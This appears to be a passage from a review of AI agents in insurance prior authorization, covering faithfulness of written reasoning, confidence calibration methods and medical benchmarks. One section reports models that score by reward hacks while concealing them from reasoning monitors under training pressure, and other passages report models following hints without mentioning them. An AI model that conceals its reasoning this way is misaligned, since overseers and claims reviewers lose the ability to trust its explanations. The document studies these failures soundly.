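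Afolabi and colleagues concede that it's not very surprising for models trained to follow instructions to comply with a line like that. But the physician's covering letter in a prior authorization request may well contain a similar line, such as a statement that the patient meets every criterion, and a reviewer would want to know if the agent's finding rested on it. Claude's greater openness didn't make its answers safer, since it followed wrong hints about as often as the other models. Afolabi and colleagues describe a similar result from *MedOmni-45°* (2025), a medical benchmark with seven hint conditions, on which no model combined strong performance with safe handling of the hints.

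Another of their experiments more closely resembles the evidence links in payer software. Each model had to answer in up to five steps, giving a reason and an exact quotation from the question for each. The team then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. On average, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The other quotations may still have influenced the answers, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model can use one of them but manage without it. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound. They also found that removals corrected ChatGPT's wrong answers at a higher rate than they made its right ones wrong, but ChatGPT had only about eight wrong answers.

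All these percentages depend on the wording of the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) used six kinds of hint, worded more explicitly than Anthropic's, which may raise both the share of hints that models follow and the share they mention.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, raises the deeper objection that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the two researchers applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed the mention test, and for some models more than half counted as faithful. In the invented case, a ticked box might lead a model to read an ambiguous note generously. The sentence about the note would then be a real step towards the answer, even though the box goes unmentioned.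 This is a fair correction to the claim that such explanations are fabricated, but the reviewer still doesn't learn about the box.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can make explanations less complete. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended.

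Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. This was a small run, and Google did not use it in any production model.

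OpenAI had reported the same pattern a year and a half earlier in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehavior in place and led models to hide their intent. Google now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage of its report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward in training that affected several models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

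Showing a model's reasoning to graders during training doesn't always do detectable damage. OpenAI disclosed that its graders had seen the reasoning in some recent training and presented evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis.

A health software company could create this pressure unintentionally by rewarding rationales that clinicians rated as well grounded and penalizing those that mentioned relying on the request form. The model might learn to stop relying on the form, or only to stop mentioning it. Google's result suggests that the company should measure reliance on the form directly, for example by changing the form and checking whether the finding changes.

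### When checking the claim is enough

A claims reviewer could reasonably reply that the model's inner process does not matter. If the agent reports that the patient completed five weeks of physiotherapy without relief, and the discharge letter in the file confirms it, the finding on C is right whether the model used the letter or the ticked box. Human reviewers' reasons are not fully visible either, so payers require a documented basis for the decision.

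This reply is sound for documented facts. The reviewer needs the right patient, the right dates and a passage that supports the claim, and can check all three without knowing how the model works. The reviewer therefore doesn't need the stated reasoning to be faithful, though people testing the software still do.

The reply is even stronger if the reviewer has a log of tool calls. When an agent searches for "physiotherapy" and opens two files, the surrounding software can record the query and the files, so the entry doesn't depend on the model's description of its work, which can be wrong. Khan and Bhuyan cite research showing that the written reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch did not always match the searches they made or the information they retrieved. A rationale such as "I reviewed all therapy records" deserves little weight if the log shows one search and no opened attachments. A trace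 can contain both kinds of entry, so the screen should distinguish what the software recorded from what the model wrote.

The reply is weaker when a finding depends on weighing evidence. Suppose the discharge letter reports "some improvement" after five weeks, and a clinic note from the following week reads "still unable to sit through a working day". Whether conservative care failed is then a matter of judgment. An agent could cite both documents accurately but base its conclusion of "met" or "not met" on something irrelevant, such as the physician's covering letter. Checking the quotations wouldn't reveal this, so the reviewer has to weigh the two documents again, preferably before reading the agent's conclusion.

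That is harder without clinical training, which many claims staff lack. Wallat and colleagues note that checking an answer to a medical question against complex documents can require a nuanced understanding of those documents. In a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 patients' questions from a public forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The two groups scored different qualities, so the study did not directly test who can spot a bad answer. It does suggest that an answer can seem trustworthy to a lay reader without being among the better ones.

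Omissions are also hard to catch, because a reviewer can check only the claims on the screen. For example, a file might contain a note that the patient had to stop taking anti-inflammatory drugs because of a stomach ulcer, which might satisfy Medicare's alternative for people who can't tolerate conservative care. If the agent reports only "no record of completed physiotherapy", its statement is true but omits a fact that could change the outcome. The log helps if it shows that the agent never opened the note. If the agent did open it, the log can't show why the note didn't affect the decision, and the reviewer will find the note only by reading the file.

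Bias against a group of patients may be invisible in any single file. For example, two patients' records might contain the same vague sentence, "doing home exercises for a month, not much better". The agent might accept this as failed conservative care for one patient but report "not documented" for the other, whose record mentions an interpreter. Both rationales quote the sentence accurately and both readings are defensible, so a reviewer who saw only one of the files would have no reason to object. A payer can look for the pattern by changing only the patient's recorded language, race or age in otherwise identical files and counting how often the finding changes. The written reasoning can't be relied on to reveal the cause, since models often failed to mention a hint as blunt as "the correct answer is option B".

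## What does a confidence level mean, and how is it produced?

A written rationale can leave out what produced a finding, so many systems also display a confidence level. What that level means depends on which statement it describes and on how well such levels have matched results in cases where the right answer is known.

### Which statement the number describes

In the invented case, a 0.95 beside criterion B might be the chance that the agent copied two dates correctly from the record. It might instead be the chance that B is met, which could be lower because the pain may have gone away between those dates. It might also apply to the recommendation on the whole request, or be the chance that a human reviewer would agree with that recommendation.

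Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.98 that criterion A is met, 0.95 for B and 0.70 for C. If the three are independent, the chance that all are met is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.65. Otherwise, the chance depends on how often the criteria fail together. It is at most 0.70, the chance for C alone, and reaches that only if C fails whenever A or B does. It is lowest, at 0.63, if no two criteria ever fail together, because the chances of failure (0.02, 0.05 and 0.30) then add up to 0.37.

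The range is narrow here because C accounts for most of the doubt. If a policy has nine criteria, each with a 0.95 probability of being met, the probability that all nine are met is 0.63 if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95 without that assumption. A developer who wants one number for the whole request therefore has to test it on whole requests.

The 0.70 for C is odd because the file contains only a referral. The model may have learned from its training text that many people referred to physiotherapy go, and 0.70 could be a reasonable estimate for this patient. But the payer is asking about the record, so the number to show is the confidence that "the record does not document C", which might be 0.97.

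Agreement with a reviewer is the easiest of these things to measure, since payers already store their reviewers' decisions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models' confidence in each diagnosis, rated out of five, with how often dermatologists agreed. Higher ratings went with more agreement, but every model was overconfident. A score calibrated to agreement also reflects the reviewers' mistakes. If a payer's reviewers habitually accept a referral as proof of treatment, the score will be high when the model makes the same mistake.

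### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if, among all findings stated at a level *p*, a share *p* prove right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. An evaluator sorts the findings into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of findings in each bin:

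ECE = Σ (findings in bin ÷ all findings) × |share right − average confidence|

A system can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) while making its confidence levels less useful to a reviewer. Suppose it states 0.9 confidence for 100 findings, of which 80 are right, and 0.6 for another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE, which is their average weighted by the number of findings, is 0.05. If the system instead stated 0.7 for all 200, the ECE would be zero because 140 of them, or 70%, are right, but the reviewer could no longer tell which findings are more likely to be right.

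The missing property is discrimination, which means ranking correct findings above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

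The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right finding and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

| Stated confidence for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |

The miscalibrated system gets a slightly better Brier score than the one that states 0.70 for everything. The Brier score is best when the system keeps its ranking and corrects the 0.9 to 0.8. That correction doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that a system is well calibrated, as *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) points out.

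### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence level is to ask the model for one. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical exams. Each model answered a question, then was given its own answer back and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. This method takes one short extra call and works with any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration. Similarly, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

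A model that is right 89% of the time can get a low ECE, like those above, by answering "90" every time. Models generate the stated number as they do any other text, and they tend to repeat a few values. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for a confidence score. The typical score was between 90 and 100 for every model, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the model was right. In the dermatology study, the average rating for the leading diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 out of five for all three models, and it hardly varied with how difficult the dermatologists had found the case.

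Rewording the prompt doesn't reliably improve calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several prompting strategies on small models answering questions about medical images, and none helped consistently.

### Token probabilities

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A developer can read those probabilities instead of asking the model for a score. The prompt must restrict the model to a short answer, such as "met", "not met" or "not documented". If the model puts 0.60 on "not documented", 0.25 on "met" and 0.05 on "not met", with the rest on other words, dividing 0.60 by the three answers' total of 0.90 gives about 0.67 for "not documented". This takes almost no extra computation.

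Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC for all nine models, with a range of 0.70–0.87 against 0.51–0.70 for stated confidence. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1-70b, at 0.84 against 0.58. An older study, from 2023, seems to conflict with these results. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), it found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in chat-tuned models such as GPT-4. Both results may hold, because the 2023 study measured calibration on general-knowledge questions, and a score can be better calibrated but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

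Many developers can't use the method because some companies that run the models don't release the probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason. The method also depends on the form of the answer. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) found that Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, often answered with an Arabic letter instead of the expected Latin one. Counting only Latin letters would have missed about half the probability.

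A deeper problem with longer answers is that the average token probability can hide the model's initial doubt. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it wrote in five tokens. The model was very unsure about the first, "Ant", but once it had written that, the other four were highly predictable, so the average probability was 0.754. The probability of an agent's final word has the same weakness, because after a page of argument that C is met, "met" is a very likely next word even if the argument is poor.

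### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to run the model several times with some randomness and measure how often the answers agree. The RISA Labs pipeline described earlier did this with ten runs per checklist item. If seven runs give "not documented" for C and three give "met", the agreement is 0.70.

Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers:

1. Generate several answers, typically five or ten.
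2. Group those that mean the same thing. For free text, a second model checks whether each answer implies the other.
3. Let *p* be the share of answers in each group, and compute H = −Σ *p* log *p*.

H is zero when every answer falls into one group and rises as the answers spread out. To get a confidence between 0 and 1, researchers can divide H by its maximum and subtract the result from 1. For the seven-to-three split with three possible findings, this gives 0.44. The same ten answers produce a confidence of 0.70 or 0.44, depending on the formula, and neither can be read as the probability of being right until someone has checked it against outcomes.

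*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, reports that generating ten answers takes ten times the computation of generating one, and comparing pairs of answers adds more. It also notes that the model that compares the answers can put equivalent short answers into separate groups, which makes the main model look less certain than it is.

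Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a model that repeats the same wrong answer five times, so its entropy is zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions and got an AUROC of only 0.58. For an agent, the repeated error may be in the search. If all ten runs miss the scanned discharge letter, they will agree that C is undocumented.

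### A separate verifier

A verifier is a second process that scores the agent's work. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called GLEAN and tests it on an agent that diagnosed three abdominal diseases from hospital records. GLEAN retrieves a clinical guideline for the agent's final diagnosis. For each step the agent took, it asks a language model whether the step fits the guideline and uses the token probability of "yes" as the score. It adds up the log-odds of these scores, giving later steps more weight. A regression fitted to 100 past runs with known outcomes converts the total into a probability.

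Asking a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether the diagnosis was true gave an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.37, while the full method gave 0.86 and 0.04. Replacing the guideline with an empty placeholder reduced the AUROC to 0.63, so the guideline's content mattered a great deal. Measuring agreement across 16 runs worked about as well as GLEAN with one guideline on diverticulitis (0.90 against 0.89), but worse on pancreatitis (0.76 against 0.82), where the agent more often repeated the same mistake.

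The researchers picked the test runs so that half were right and half were wrong. An agent that is right nine times in ten would need recalibration, because the same score would mean a higher chance of being right.

The verifier in this test was also the same model as the agent. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that one language model is not an independent check on another, because their errors tend to have the same causes. Yin adds that confirming a proposed answer doesn't show that nothing was missed. A verifier that reads only the agent's trace has no information about the discharge letter either.

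### Recalibration on past cases

Any of these scores can be adjusted once there are enough past cases with known answers. The simplest adjustment is a lookup table. If past findings with a score of 0.9 were right 80% of the time, the screen shows 0.8 for a new finding with that score.

Temperature scaling does this with a single number. The model's raw scores for the possible answers, called logits, normally pass through a formula that turns them into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a constant T:

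*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

Here *z*ₖ is the logit for answer *k*, and the developer chooses the T that best fits the past cases. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. On a question with two possible answers, T = 2 lowers a probability of 0.98 to 0.875 and one of 0.70 to 0.60.

Mariya applied temperature scaling to two small models, using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. On the English set, Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of 0.95 but was right only 56% of the time. Scaling with a temperature of 8.7 cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.39 to 0.07. Across both models and languages, scaling reduced calibration error by 82–93%.

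Scaling did not make the models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. After scaling, 98% of Jais's confidences on the Arabic questions were close to the level of guessing, and so was its accuracy. Its ECE was good, at 0.04, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Jais was much like the system that states 0.70 for everything, because it gave almost all its answers about the same confidence.

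### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a score, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.10.
2. Collect *m* past cases with known answers that played no part in training or recalibrating the model.
3. For each, compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
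4. Put these values in ascending order and take the one in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.10, this is the 90th. Call it *q*.
5. For a new case, include every answer whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose *q* is 0.80, and for criterion C the model gives 0.67 to "not documented", 0.28 to "met" and 0.05 to "not met". The set contains the first two answers. A reviewer learns that the system has ruled out "not met" but has not chosen between "not documented" and "met".

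The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new case could equally have been one of the past ones. The labels on the past cases define the right answer, so if those labels are reviewers' old decisions, the guarantee covers agreement with the reviewers.

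The probability is an average over cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Sets that contain the right answer 95% of the time for A and B but only 80% for C still average 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a stronger version that calibrates each class of answer separately, so that each has its own guarantee. A payer could do the same for each criterion, but would need enough past cases for every one.

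A coverage guarantee can hold and still be of little use. In Mariya's tests, coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, the sets contained on average 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic, while randomly chosen sets would have needed to contain 90% of the options to reach the same coverage.

Coverage can also fall short in practice. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) used a version based on 20 sampled answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8%, but Llama-3.1-70B reached only 85.5%, with sets that averaged barely more than one answer. Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions.

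### Comparisons on medical questions

No method works best in every setting. Testoni and Calixto compared asking the model for its confidence, token probabilities and semantic entropy in ten open models, using 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. Semantic entropy did best overall, in both calibration and ranking. Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods with Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 583 cases that required an open-ended diagnosis. Asking the model separated right from wrong diagnoses best on two of their three datasets. On the third, which came from licensing exam questions, it did poorly and agreement did best. One token-based method, used with the same model, had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam questions and 0.50 on simulated consultations. A vendor's result on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how well its method will work on a task such as reading payer files.

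In *Jev in Medicine*, the newest comparison, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, against Jev. They asked GPT-6 Sol for a probability for each option. Jev generates no text and outputs a probability for each option directly, and its developer trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies. The table gives results for GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning.

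| Question set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Share stated at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (1,373) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| Research abstracts (500) | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Difficult diagnoses (915) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |
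| | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |

On the exam questions, Jev was much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, but this brought little practical advantage. Each model was right about 94% of the time on roughly the most confident half of its answers. GPT-6 Sol's confidence levels were too high, but it made fewer errors overall and ranked its answers by confidence well enough to match Jev on that half. On the difficult diagnoses, Jev was wrong about a quarter of the time even when it reported a confidence of 0.9 or more.

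The research abstracts come closest to a payer's task, because the model has to judge what a given text supports. The right answer was "maybe" for 55 of them, meaning the evidence was inconclusive. GPT-6 Sol chose it for 25.5% of these and Jev for 27.3%. The exam set also included 162 questions for which the right answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of these and Jev for 10.5%. The researchers did not warn either model that some questions might be unanswerable, and they cite earlier work in which such a warning helped GPT-4o considerably.

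The difficulty with criterion C is missing information. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 exam questions and added increasingly strong warnings that details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, with GPT-5's average going from 0.81 without a warning to 0.80 with the strongest one. This steady confidence was roughly correct, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers' conclusion that the models failed to register uncertainty therefore seems too harsh.

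In their other, more worrying experiment, they replaced the right option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose this option between 16% and 38% of the time. GPT-5 chose it for only 19% of questions, but its average confidence fell to 0.69. GPT-4o chose it twice as often, yet was more than 80% confident in a wrong answer on 43% of questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

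Ren and colleagues conclude that a medical confidence score should reflect both whether there is enough information and whether the answer fits it. Their method, MedConf, looks up the expected symptoms of a proposed diagnosis, marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and has the model derive a score from those marks. With Llama-3.1 on the simulated consultations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other methods. A payer's system could check a file in the same way against a policy, which already lists what the file must contain.

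### When conditions change

Calibration describes a model on a particular set of cases, so it can fail when the cases change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one hospital runs its own physiotherapy clinic and files every note. When the agent finds no notes there and concludes that the patient did not complete treatment, it may be right 90% of the time. At another hospital, where patients attend outside clinics that rarely send notes, the agent could give the same output, including its confidence level, but might be right only half the time.

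A new policy can do similar damage. If a payer raises the requirement from four weeks of conservative care to six, past cases with five weeks are still labeled "met" when they should be "not met". Recalibrating on those old labels gives the wrong correction. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the old and new cases are not exchangeable.

Methods that correct calibration on one set of questions often work poorly on another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence and combined the scores from repeated answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds, which still only matched the untrained model's error on familiar questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters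 Most* (2026) reports that confidence was nearly useless for separating right from wrong answers on specialist-level medical questions, and that five correction methods failed to fix this. One of the methods detected that the questions differed from the familiar set, but could not identify which ones the model would get right.

A confidence level can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. If 1,000 findings are all stated at 0.90, and they are right 92% of the time for 900 patients and 72% of the time for the other 100, then exactly 90% are right overall and the ECE is zero. Boie and colleagues found such differences between specialties, with an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, few enough that even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.02 or more by chance,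 but chance doesn't explain a gap this wide.

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's identity, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", to 2,364 exam questions about adult patients. The sentence was not meant to bear on the answer. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points while its confidence stayed the same, so its overconfidence grew by about that much. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, lost 7 points of accuracy, and its Brier score worsened by 32%. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by 6%, from a very low 0.07. The Brier score also rises when accuracy falls, so these percentages overstate the change in calibration. Even so, a payer would want to calculate calibration separately for each group it can identify, with enough cases in each to tell a real gap from chance.

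### What "high" has to mean

Many products replace the number with "high", "medium" or "low". This avoids false precision, but it makes a poorly calibrated score harder to notice. One vendor's "high" might begin at 0.70 and another's at 0.95. If a model gives nearly every case the same rating, as the dermatology models did, almost everything will be "high" and the reviewer will learn nothing from the label.

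A confidence label gets its meaning when someone counts how often findings with that label are correct. For example, a vendor could report "High: of 400 findings on criterion C with this label last quarter, an independent review of the full file confirmed 372 (93%)." With 400 cases, the true rate is probably between 90% and 95%. A reviewer can see from this which statement the label covers and who judged whether the findings were correct. The vendor has to count again whenever the model, the policy or the mix of hospitals changes.

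## How well do current systems cite, investigate and judge their own certainty?

The most basic measure is how often a cited source supports the claim attached to it. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a well-known early attempt to measure this with a program called SourceCheckup. They asked seven popular models 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from the answers. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

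Four of the researchers explained the method in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article about an earlier version of the study. The program generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate (a reference work for physicians) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It splits each answer into statements, and GPT-4 judges whether any source cited in the answer supports each one. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

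In that earlier version, four of the five models often invented web addresses. The fifth searched the web before answering, which solved that problem, but many of its statements were still unsupported. For example, one answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the source covered only biphasic ones.

GPT-4o's unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of its answers. If each answer had five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, 17% of answers would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's were. So one bad citation is a good reason to check the others in the same answer.

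### Support when the model has the document

Those models are old, and they could cite sources from the whole web. An agent that reviews a patient's file works from a fixed set of documents. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) tested models that also worked this way at the US National Institutes of Health, in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. GPT-5 and two older models read reports of 97 randomized trials and judged the risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in a trial distorted its result. The models answered a standard set of questions about each trial and explained each answer. A search program then picked the five passages of the report that best matched the question, answer and explanation, and GPT-5 judged whether these passages supported the answer.

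On average, the passages supported 60–65% of the answers, with GPT-5 slightly ahead at 64%. Accuracy was much higher. When Liang and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories, GPT-5's overall verdict matched the human reviewers' on every trial, but the passages supported only about 63% of those verdicts.

This gap probably overstates the problem. The models did not choose the passages, so some answers may have counted as unsupported because the search missed the right page. Support rose substantially as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three and then to five, and they did not test more than five. An overall verdict on a trial also depends on many facts, and there may be no single passage that states it. Support was highest, at about 80%, for questions about how the trial assigned patients to treatments, and below 60% for questions about missing outcome data.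 Liang and colleagues suggest that clearer reporting may explain some of this difference. Criterion C could also be hard to support with a passage, because a file may describe the treatment without stating that it failed.

### Recalling a guideline and using it

A model also has to connect the facts in a file to the right rule. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Physicians wrote the marking scheme and linked each medical claim in it to a passage in a particular version of a source, so "traceable" refers to the marking scheme, not the models' answers.

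All ten models correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations. They did much worse on 852 short cases that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, earning 29% to 66% of the available points. They scored 18% to 45% on another 365 cases, which gave a full laboratory report with little context and required the model to identify the problem itself.

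On the laboratory cases, the models earned on average 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 17% for matching it to evidence, 37% for applying the evidence and 16% for the recommendation. They probably scored lower on matching than on applying because the matching points required them to state the rule and name a source for it. A model that used the right rule without naming its source would have lost those points.

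The low scores therefore partly reflect what the answers left out, and the two models that the researchers asked for longer answers scored higher. A payer's software supplies both the question and the policy, so the short cases are closer to payer use. On those cases, even the best model, a medical one called Baichuan-M4, missed a third of the points.

### Prior authorization letters

Models do better when someone has already gathered and organized the facts. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write letters for 45 invented patients. The prompt gave the diagnosis, requested treatment and full treatment history, including the length and outcome of each earlier treatment. They left out the insurer's likely objection to test whether the models would anticipate it. All three models averaged more than 97% of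 the available marks.

Every model lost marks on a request for knee injections under a Medicare Advantage plan. The plan required documented failure of steroid injections and physical therapy. All three letters included the relevant history, but none presented it as meeting that requirement. A letter for the epidural injection could similarly describe a patient's physiotherapy without pointing out that it meets criterion C.

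The letters also lacked administrative details. About half of the other models' letters contained a billing code for the treatment, but none of GPT-4o's did. Only Claude stated how long the authorization should last, in 27% of its letters. Awan and Raza count these as gaps, but the prompt did not supply billing codes. They also recorded only whether a letter had a code, not whether it was correct. A practice can add a missing code from its billing system but might not notice a wrong one.

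Awan and Raza report no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters, but they checked only five in detail, and the models were unlikely to invent facts they had already been given. A harder test would be to give a model the file that records only a referral to physiotherapy and check whether the letter describes the treatment as completed.

### Auditing 750 hospital cases

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of agents on real records. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, led the project. Clinicians wrote 25 audit questions, such as whether staff had followed a treatment protocol or whether a patient had developed a complication. The researchers applied each question to 30 patients from the de-identified records of one academic medical center, for a total of 750 cases.

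For each case, the agent receives a short question and has to find the evidence itself. It can search notes, laboratory results, medications and orders, run calculations, and consult a library of guidelines and other policies. The library is the same for every case, so the agent has to work out which documents apply. Software logs every search and calculation. The agent then writes a report with citations, a confidence level and one of four verdicts: "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

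One test question is whether a patient had a CT or MRI scan during an intensive care stay. The verdict is "yes" only if the record contains both an order and a radiology report confirming that the scan took place. If staff cancelled the order and there is no report, the verdict is "lack of data". The referral in the invented case resembles an order without a report. The 16 systems tested gave the right verdict on this question in 81% of cases on average.

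"Medically ambiguous" is for cases where the evidence is available but does not settle the question. For example, kidney injury after a CT scan is judged by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The usual thresholds for that rise do not apply to a patient on long-term dialysis, so more test results would not help.

Chatrath and colleagues tested each system once on every case. A system here means a model together with the software that runs it as an agent. Their main measures were:

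- Accuracy: the share of cases in which the system's verdict matched the reference verdict exactly.
- Defect-free accuracy: the same share, but a correct verdict counts only if the agent took none of the shortcuts that the clinicians had prohibited for that question.
- Claim precision: the share of the report's claims about the patient that the cited evidence supports.
- Finding coverage: the share of the required findings that the report addresses, including findings that something is absent.
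- Policy recall: the share of the governing policies that the report cites.
- Over-commitment: how often the system answered "yes" or "no" when the reference verdict was one of the other two.
- Over-abstention: how often it did the reverse.
- Expected calibration error (ECE): the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

The table shows eight of the 16 systems, chosen to include the highest and lowest result on nearly every measure. All figures except ECE are percentages.

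| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Claim precision | Finding coverage | Policy recall | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 96.4 | 76.3 | 58.6 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 0.064 |
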